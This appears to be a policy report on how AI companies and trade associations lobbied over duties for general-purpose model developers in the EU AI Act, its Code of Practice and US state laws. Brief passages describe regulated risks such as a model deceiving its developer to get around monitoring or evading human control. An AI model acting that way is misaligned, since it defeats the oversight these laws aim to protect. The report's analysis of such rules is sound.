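# Industry positions on general-purpose AI model obligations in European and American legislation

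## What duties are at issue, and who speaks for the industry?

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data that can do many different tasks, such as writing code, summarising a contract and answering a medical question. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama are examples. Since 2022, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have proposed duties for the developers of these models that apply regardless of what customers later do with them. Companies have responded with letters, consultation papers and private lobbying, often through trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby on their shared interests.

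### A duty on the model and a duty on the use

The EU AI Act covers any model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider brings it to market. It excepts models still in research or prototyping (full definition in Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). California, New York and Illinois use an older term, "foundation model", for a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The two definitions cover much the same models.

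Suppose a hospital builds software that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes, using a language model from a large developer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sets out each party's duties in such a case. The model's provider must document how it developed and tested the model, and must tell the businesses that build on it what the model can and cannot do. These duties apply even if the provider has no hospital customers. The hospital is a "deployer", meaning an organisation that puts an AI system to a particular use. If the software counts as high-risk under the Act, the hospital must train its staff, have people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it turns out to be dangerous. Because this hospital also built the software, it takes on the builder's duties too, including risk management and a formal check that the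 product meets the rules. If it retrains the model heavily on its own records, it may also become the provider of a new model. Teichmann considers the threshold for this one of the Act's grey areas.

The duties are split according to what each party controls. Only the developer chooses the training data and can test the model before anyone else has it, while only the hospital can make sure that a doctor checks the output. A rule on medical uses doesn't address theft of the model from the developer's servers, or harm that arises while the developer is still using the model internally. If the law regulated only models, it would not stop a hospital from ignoring the instructions that come with the model.

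### The duties

Nine kinds of duty recur in the laws and bills: documentation, published safety frameworks, risk assessment before training or release, shutdown capability, security of model weights, incident reporting, third-party audits, whistleblower protection, and liability with penalties.

Documentation is the lightest duty. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what the EU requires of every provider: a technical file, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires a "transparency report" when a developer releases a frontier model, which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The report covers details such as the release date, languages, intended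 uses and any restrictions. A developer can put all this in the model card it would publish anyway.

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the framework must cover ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the developer's response to them and its internal use of its models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standard, so the developer decides what to say on each topic. However, the developer must comply with the framework it has published, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

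The frameworks in the state laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. The EU's counterpart, "systemic risk", is looser. The European Commission describes it as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, and the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers effects on public health, fundamental rights and society. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave),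 and reduce the risks they find.

A law on risk assessment can require developers to act or only to disclose. SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that preceded SB 53, took the stricter approach. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to have a safety protocol in place before training began and to assess the finished model before using or releasing it. The bill prohibited release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments by the time of release, but it has no ban on release.

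SB 1047 would also have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", meaning that they could stop training and stop every copy of the model under their control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1047* (2024) to reassure open-source developers. The state laws that followed contain no shutdown requirement. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would only have had developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to the same committee.

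Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model. SB 1047 called for protection even against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a public authority about serious safety failures within a set time. The deadline is 15 days in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois and under SB 1047. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. SB 1047 made the theft of model weights reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas the three state laws count theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report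 a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is harmed, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. All three states require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer complies with the law or follows its own framework. This differs from an outside evaluation, in which experts test the model itself. Among the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires one every year from 2028, by an auditor who has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee does not depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

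Whistleblower protection bars a developer from silencing or punishing staff who report dangers. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. SB 1047 also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who did this work. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section.

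Maximum penalties differ by more than a factor of ten. California's is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and neither gives private citizens a new right to sue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. For violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, those maximums started at about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages.

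### Thresholds

Most of these duties begin at a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating the operations used is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, but below the American states' threshold for a frontier model, 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the states' threshold.

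Legislators like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. To allow for the proxy's limits, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and can change the threshold itself. SB 53 instead has a state department recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

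Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed the American threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The states add a revenue threshold, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Polk, a law firm, calls New York's version a two-tier system, and the other two states have the same system. Every frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but only large ones must also publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing those penalties.

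All three state laws can apply to developers based elsewhere. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the Illinois law to the California and New York models. In Europe, the voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet the Act's rules on general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Code to July 2025.

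| Law | Date | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | Model duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | All general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission; RiskTemplate |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary | As in the Act | DLA Piper |
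| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Davis Polk |
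| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in SB 53 | Morrison Foerster |

Congress has passed no comparable law. Some federal bills from 2025 and 2026 would create duties for frontier developers, and others would preempt (override) state law.

### The associations

General business associations speak for employers of every kind. The US Chamber of Commerce works mainly in Washington, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) works mainly in Sacramento. Most of their members buy AI rather than develop it, so these groups care about duties on deployers at least as much as duties on model developers.

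The technology associations are closer to the developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is more than 50 years old and has offices for American states, Brussels and London. Its members have included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. CCIA's *State Legislation* says the association's members employ over 1.6 million people. TechNet represents technology executives and lobbies in state capitals as well as Washington. NetChoice represents internet companies and is best known for suing states over their online-speech laws. Chamber of Progress describes itself as centre-left. It calls the companies that fund it "partners" and says they have no vote on its positions. In Brussels, DigitalEurope combines large companies with national trade associations, while DOT Europe represents internet platforms.

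BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) both represent software companies. BSA's members, including Microsoft, sell mostly to other companies, and many build products on models that someone else trained. SIIA's members also include publishers and data companies. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) represents investors in start-ups. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with universities and smaller companies, promotes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

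These memberships overlap heavily. They change from year to year, but Google has belonged to CCIA, TechNet, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, and Meta has belonged to several of the same groups as well as the AI Alliance. A letter signed by four associations may therefore represent the views of the same few large companies. It may also leave out disagreements among their members, because each association needs a position its members can tolerate, and a member that dislikes the result can stay quiet or write its own letter.

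### Positions and the documents that record them

In California, groups register formal positions on a bill, and committee staff list them at the end of their analysis. "Oppose unless amended" means that a group opposes the bill but names changes that would end its opposition. The September 2025 list for SB 53 includes Chamber of Progress and a "Business Software Association", presumably BSA, under "oppose". It includes CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet under "oppose unless amended".

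A label does not show whether a group wants small changes or the removal of the bill's central provisions, so readers need to check the group's letter. Labels may also be out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update theirs after amendments the week before. Neither Congress nor the European Parliament keeps a comparable register, so readers have to determine positions there from the documents themselves.

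Those documents vary in their value as evidence. Letters to legislators are the most specific, since they usually quote a clause and ask for a change, but many survive only as excerpts that committee staff chose. Submissions to public consultations are longer and broader, though the organizations submitting them know that competitors, journalists and regulators will read them. Private lobby papers can show what a company asked for when it did not expect the public to read it, but they mostly come to light through leaks or freedom-of-information requests, so the available papers are a haphazard sample. Press statements and blog posts show a company's general attitude but seldom the wording it wants. Lobbying disclosures record spending and the issues lobbied on, but usually not which side the lobbyist took.

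## Why did industry want the EU AI Act to regulate uses and not models?

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A model with no particular purpose fitted none of the categories. According to Council minutes, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated" (quoted in Schyns, 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory).

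Much of the industry spent the next two and a half years defending that first design. Companies argued that a general-purpose model is risky only in certain uses, so whoever chooses such a use should bear the duties. The Mozilla Foundation and a group of AI researchers objected that the 2021 draft in effect exempted the original developers from several requirements, and they asked for rules covering a model's whole life cycle.

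### How models entered the law

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, added general-purpose AI to its draft in November 2021. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed that providers of general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements and check their own compliance. According to Schyns, Google told the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to providers, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. In September 2022 BSA (2022) and nine other associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They called the proposed obligations virtually impossible to meet and warned of harm to open-source development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) also wanted lawmakers to return to regulating specific uses.

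In its common position of December 2022, the Council told the Commission to assess the impact and consult before deciding which requirements to apply to general-purpose AI. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the Act, which gave developers of foundation models separate duties. According to Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), developers would have to assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. These duties would apply however customers used the model.

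### What can a deployer know or fix?

Suppose a company uses a large developer's language model to build software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems like this one include rules on training data, technical documentation, accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

A company that uses a model to rank job applicants knows things that the model's developer does not, such as which jobs are on offer and how much weight recruiters give to the ranking. It can also have a person review each rejection. Google told the Commission that a model developer would find rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". American officials took up the argument in an informal diplomatic paper, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). They pointed out that the Act treats risk management as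 a continuing process, while a supplier may see little of how customers use its system. This part of the argument is convincing, because a developer can't supervise recruiters it doesn't know about.

However, a company that builds on another firm's model can't inspect the data behind it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, made this point article by article in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. Many of its members build on other companies' models and have no access to the source data that Article 10 covers. They can't write the full technical documentation required by Article 11 or build in the accuracy and robustness required by Article 15, and they would have to take the developer's word for its risk and quality management.

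A deployer that finds a fault can filter the model's output or switch to another model. If the weights are open, a deployer with enough money and skill can also retrain the model. Otherwise only the developer can correct the fault, and until it does, every other firm that builds on the model has to find and work around the same fault.

Microsoft went further than Google, telling the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that nobody could meet "any of the requirements for high risk" without knowing a tool's purpose. That is an overstatement, because a developer can document its training data, test how easily users get around its safeguards and protect the model from theft without knowing who the customers will be. Two groups in Parliament that leaned towards industry's position still accepted some duties of this kind. The liberal Renew group proposed that original providers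 meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the centre-right European People's Party added risk management, data governance and transparency. The European Conservatives and Reformists accepted none of these duties, and under their amendment a general-purpose system would not by itself fall under the Act.

How much a developer can see also depends on how it distributes the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, a connection to a model running on the developer's own servers. It told EU officials that this let it review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download gives up most of that control.

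The argument for regulating uses is weakest for harms that involve no regulated use. Someone who asks a chatbot to write malware isn't a deployer who will comply with the Act. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argued that the law bans malware but doesn't regulate the C programming language, even though people can write malware in it (quoted in Willison, 2023). The comparison fails because C gives an attacker no knowledge of how to attack, whereas a language model can supply the knowledge and write the program. The model's developer can train it to refuse such requests. These refusals are unreliable, and users of open models can often remove them, but a hospital or an employer that deploys the model can't add them for everyone else.

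Philipp Hacker, a law professor, wrote in Verfassungsblog (2023) that poor security in a model can open a back door into many of the applications that depend on it.

### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the draft Act. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023. OpenAI raised four points and proposed changes for each.

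OpenAI's most important objection was to an exemption in the French draft. A provider could avoid the general-purpose duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not studying misuse, since those that did would have such reasons and lose the exemption. It proposed exempting a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. Parliament's 2023 text made the exemption largely unnecessary because it didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

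OpenAI also opposed a proposal in Parliament to classify many generative systems as high-risk, including any that produced text a reader could mistake for human writing. The company feared this would cover GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead. Parliament left the proposal out of its final text.

The third point was about the draft's requirement that providers repeat the formal compliance check on a high-risk system after any "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety and require providers to reverse any that turned out to cause harm. The final Act exempts only changes that the provider had already planned for in the original check. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might not be subject to these checks anyway.

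OpenAI also asked lawmakers to narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment to exclude tools that draft job advertisements or exam questions for a person to edit. Lawmakers later added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or have no material effect on them. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

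The later texts therefore matched what OpenAI wanted on three of the four points. This doesn't show that the white paper caused the changes, since Google and Microsoft had also pressed the main argument. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Leufer summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair to OpenAI's first proposal, which would have made misuse assessments a legal condition of the exemption, though OpenAI proposed no outside check on them.

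### The open letter of June 2023

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives published an open letter against the rules for foundation models that Parliament had voted for two weeks earlier. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) lists the chief executives of Renault and Siemens among the signatories. Most signatories came from companies that use AI or invest in it. Mistral's three founders and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed.

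The letter *Artificial Intelligence* objected that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use. It predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw, but gave no estimate of the costs. It called for the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU regulator.

The same executives wrote that a duty of care in model development, standard labels for AI-generated content and safety testing before the release of new models "must be enforced". The duty of care and the safety testing would apply to developers before anyone had chosen a use for the model, so the letter is poor evidence that European business rejected all regulation of models. Its signatories objected mainly to detailed rules in the Act itself.

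Mensch took a harder line at a conference in October 2023, where he described Mistral's models as a tool and said that the people who build applications with them are responsible for safety (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023).

### What the associations opposed and what they offered

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Four statements show what the main technology associations wanted from these negotiations. CCIA Europe led 15 associations, including BSA and DOT Europe, in the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). DOT Europe (2023) then sent the negotiators its own letter. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which had 33 signatories, mostly from national associations, addressed foundation models directly.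 Four days later, six groups including BSA and CCIA issued *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (DOT Europe, 2023).

| Statement | Opposed | Accepted or offered |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe and 14 others, 29 September | Rules for general-purpose models outside high-risk uses; duplication of copyright law | Sharing relevant information along the supply chain; a "fair balance" of responsibilities |
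| DOT Europe, 23 October | Several tiers of duties; disclosure of training data; broad labelling rules | Labels on AI-generated images and audiovisual content in "key scenarios" |
| DIGITALEUROPE, 23 November | A "high-impact" class of models; model duties beyond transparency | Transparency standards; information sharing and help with compliance for customers |
| DOT Europe and five others, 27 November | Classes based on capability without a clear link to risk; new copyright duties | A formal mechanism in the Act for telling deployers about a model's capabilities and limitations |

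In September 2022 BSA wanted general-purpose AI out of the Act, but 14 months later it was asking for a legal mechanism to pass information downstream. That mechanism would meet part of the small firms' complaint, since a deployer that knows a model's limits can plan around them. The deployer would still be responsible for faults it couldn't repair.

The September coalition also wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties did. The first option resembles the exemption OpenAI had discussed a year earlier, but without the conditions that the provider look for misuse and act on it.

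All four statements resist singling out the most capable models, or regulating models as such. CCIA Europe (2023) argued in a separate letter that small models can have as much impact as large ones, and that no evidence linked the risks to the size of the provider. DIGITALEUROPE maintained that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". These are fair criticisms of any single threshold, but they don't show that the most capable models need no extra testing. The six associations came closest to offering an alternative by asking that any measure of capability be based on scientific consensus and expert consultation.

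DIGITALEUROPE supported its case by citing an estimate that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. The estimate comes from a study for the Commission's original impact assessment, so it doesn't include the cost of model duties that lawmakers added later. If anything, it strengthens the small firms' argument, because it shows how expensive compliance could be for a company that builds a product on another company's model.

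DOT Europe argued that developers could not meet a duty to disclose training data because they collect web data continually and in such large quantities. This is a strong argument against requiring developers to list every work, but a much weaker one against requiring a summary.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

By November 2023, Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, favoured stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. These included adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023). The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for these models.

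Bareis attributes their refusal to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Bram Vranken, a lobbying researcher, writes in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of its EU relations. O had also been one of the three organisers of the June letter. Both writers opposed the companies' position, and neither documents what the companies said to ministers in private. Still, the governments' arguments closely matched the companies'. DailyAI reported that Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to compete in AI.

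Aleph Alpha's lobbying spending is a poor guide to its influence. The company declared lobbying expenses of between €30,001 and €40,000 in Germany for 2023, and lobbying staff equivalent to about a third of a full-time employee, according to the Bundestag's lobby register (2025). The German government may not have needed much persuading because it regarded the company as its national champion.

Italy, France and Germany set out their position on 18 November 2023 in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They wrote that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead.

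The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. It might include the number of parameters, the intended uses and the results of bias studies and security testing. A governance body could check the cards. The governments wanted no sanctions at first, but would consider them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches.

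The governments' plan left open the possibility of external checks and sanctions without guaranteeing them, though Bareis dismissed it as lofty principles that lacked both. The governments had also conceded that model developers should have at least one duty regardless of how their models were used.

Not all of German industry supported the three governments. The German AI Association (2023), whose chairman and chief executive had signed the June letter, welcomed the search for a compromise between the governments and Parliament.

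The fear that model rules would cripple European developers is hard to test, because the final Act was milder than the proposals they had opposed. In January 2024 Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", though he expected high compliance costs (Clark, 2024, *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*). By September 2024 the company had stopped competing to build large models (Fortune, 2024), almost a year before the Act's model duties began to apply. In March 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but told Bertuzzi (2025) that it was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. Four months later Mistral joined other companies in asking for a two-year pause (MLex, 2025, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*).

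### The firms that wanted duties on large models

Small technology firms had a commercial reason to want duties placed on model developers, because otherwise the cost of compliance would fall on the small firms. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign BSA's 2022 statement. The alliance advised those members not to sign.

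The European DIGITAL SME Alliance answered the three governments in December 2023, just before the last round of talks, with *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. The Alliance welcomed lighter rules for start-ups and medium-sized companies that build foundation models. For providers of very large models, it wanted compulsory third-party assessment of their compliance, which was more than most of the industry would accept. It suggested identifying these models by computing power, number of end users and number of business users.

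The alliance partly accepted the use-based approach. Its president, Oliver Grün, said that the law should regulate applications according to risk, and models only if they dominate the market. His argument concerns bargaining power as much as safety, since a small firm can't negotiate better documentation or a share of the liability from a supplier it depends on. According to Agence Europe, the consumer group BEUC disliked tiers for a different reason, fearing that lawmakers would adequately regulate only the largest companies' systems.

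### The two tiers in the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. As OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had sought in 2022, the final Act doesn't treat a general-purpose model as high-risk by default. But it puts duties on every provider of these models, and more on those whose models pose systemic risk.

The lower tier is close to what the associations were offering by November 2023. The six associations had suggested a duty to inform businesses that build on a model, and the small firms had demanded one. The technical documentation resembles the three governments' model cards, and the exemption for free open-source models fits the September coalition's request to support open source. The associations lost on copyright, but the Act requires only a summary of training content, far less than the full disclosure DOT Europe had called impossible.

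Parliament and the Spanish presidency demanded the upper tier, which imposes duties on adversarial testing, incident reporting and security. CCIA, DOT Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and the three governments had opposed such a tier. An open-source model loses its exemption once it crosses the threshold, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank.

The Act includes the tier that the small firms proposed, but not the third-party assessment. It also uses some of their proposed measures. Computing power determines which models are presumed to have systemic risk, and the Commission can consider the numbers of business and end users when it designates other models.

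The Act also reflects the three governments' preference for codes and delayed sanctions, in its voluntary Code of Practice and its one-year delay before fines. Unlike the governments' plan, the Act allows fines without first requiring a record of repeated breaches.

Hacker thought the upper tier was too narrow. He wanted the Act to require adversarial testing of all foundation models, and said this was already industry best practice. In June he had signed the companies' open letter, which called for safety testing before release.

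## Which commitments did model providers resist in the EU Code of Practice?

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it doesn't specify which risks they must test for, who should do the testing or how much of the results they should publish. Lawmakers left those details to a Code of Practice, due by 2 May 2025, so the argument about model rules continued after the Act passed.

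Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. That gave companies a reason to want a code they could sign. The Commission also needed their signatures, because the Code would have achieved little without the main developers.

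### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 outside experts to write the Code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 responses, and the second draft, published in December 2024, drew 336. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, two months late.

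About 1,000 participants could comment, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, but the companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Most of what is known about these workshops comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on policy, and they chose which extracts to quote from confidential lobby papers. The extracts still show what companies asked for in private.

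Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the workshops. Some 350 other organisations had no access to them, and insiders told the campaigners that the organisers never circulated the minutes they had promised. Participants in the general meetings couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others voted on them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, the organisers were saying that only minor changes were possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19.

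Google, by contrast, privately complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers were outnumbered, making up only a few dozen of the nearly 400 approved organisations. But they had more time with the people writing the text, which matters more than headcount.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the chairs' own description of the process, which lists provider workshops. A better defence is that the drafters needed to learn from developers which tests and safeguards were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act didn't require the Commission to include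 civil society.

Access may have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. Nemitz is a former Commission director, but the article argues for a stricter Code and doesn't name its source for this claim. The American government's mission to the EU also pressed the Commission, sending a letter that, according to Bloomberg, called the Code too burdensome and urged a pause in implementing the Act.

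### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The companies generally complained that the second draft exceeded the law. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, while Google and Microsoft told national governments that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accused the drafters of reviving ideas that lawmakers had already rejected, which was truer of some commitments than others.

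The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks that they could choose to consider. It put large-scale illegal discrimination in the compulsory group. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move it to the optional group. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two competitors coordinated their positions. That is likely, though they may have copied the same trade association's text.

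The third draft no longer required providers to examine discrimination unless the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to express their "great concern".

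The companies have a legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants. However, the same definition mentions effects on fundamental rights. The unsigned paper proposed instead that the list should contain risks that "can be effectively mitigated at the model level". Discrimination at least partly meets that test, because some of it comes from training data that only the developer can inspect and change.

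The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), names four risks that providers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

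Providers must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The chapter includes non-discrimination among the examples they must consider. They then decide for themselves which of these risks are systemic. A provider therefore can't ignore discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic and stop there. This is close to what Google and Microsoft had asked for.

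The AI Office might not accept such a conclusion. When enforcement began in 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* described threats to fundamental rights, like the four compulsory risks, as something providers of the most advanced models must address.

### Outside evaluators

The complaint that the Code revived ideas left out of the Act is strongest for outside assessment. The Act doesn't include the compulsory third-party assessment that small firms had wanted, but the second draft of the Code included a version of it. The unsigned paper warned that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and said that "independent testing should be preferred".

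The worry about a bottleneck was reasonable, because few organisations could test a frontier model for, say, its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon. The argument about intellectual property is weaker, because a company can let evaluators use a model under a confidentiality agreement without giving them its weights or training methods.

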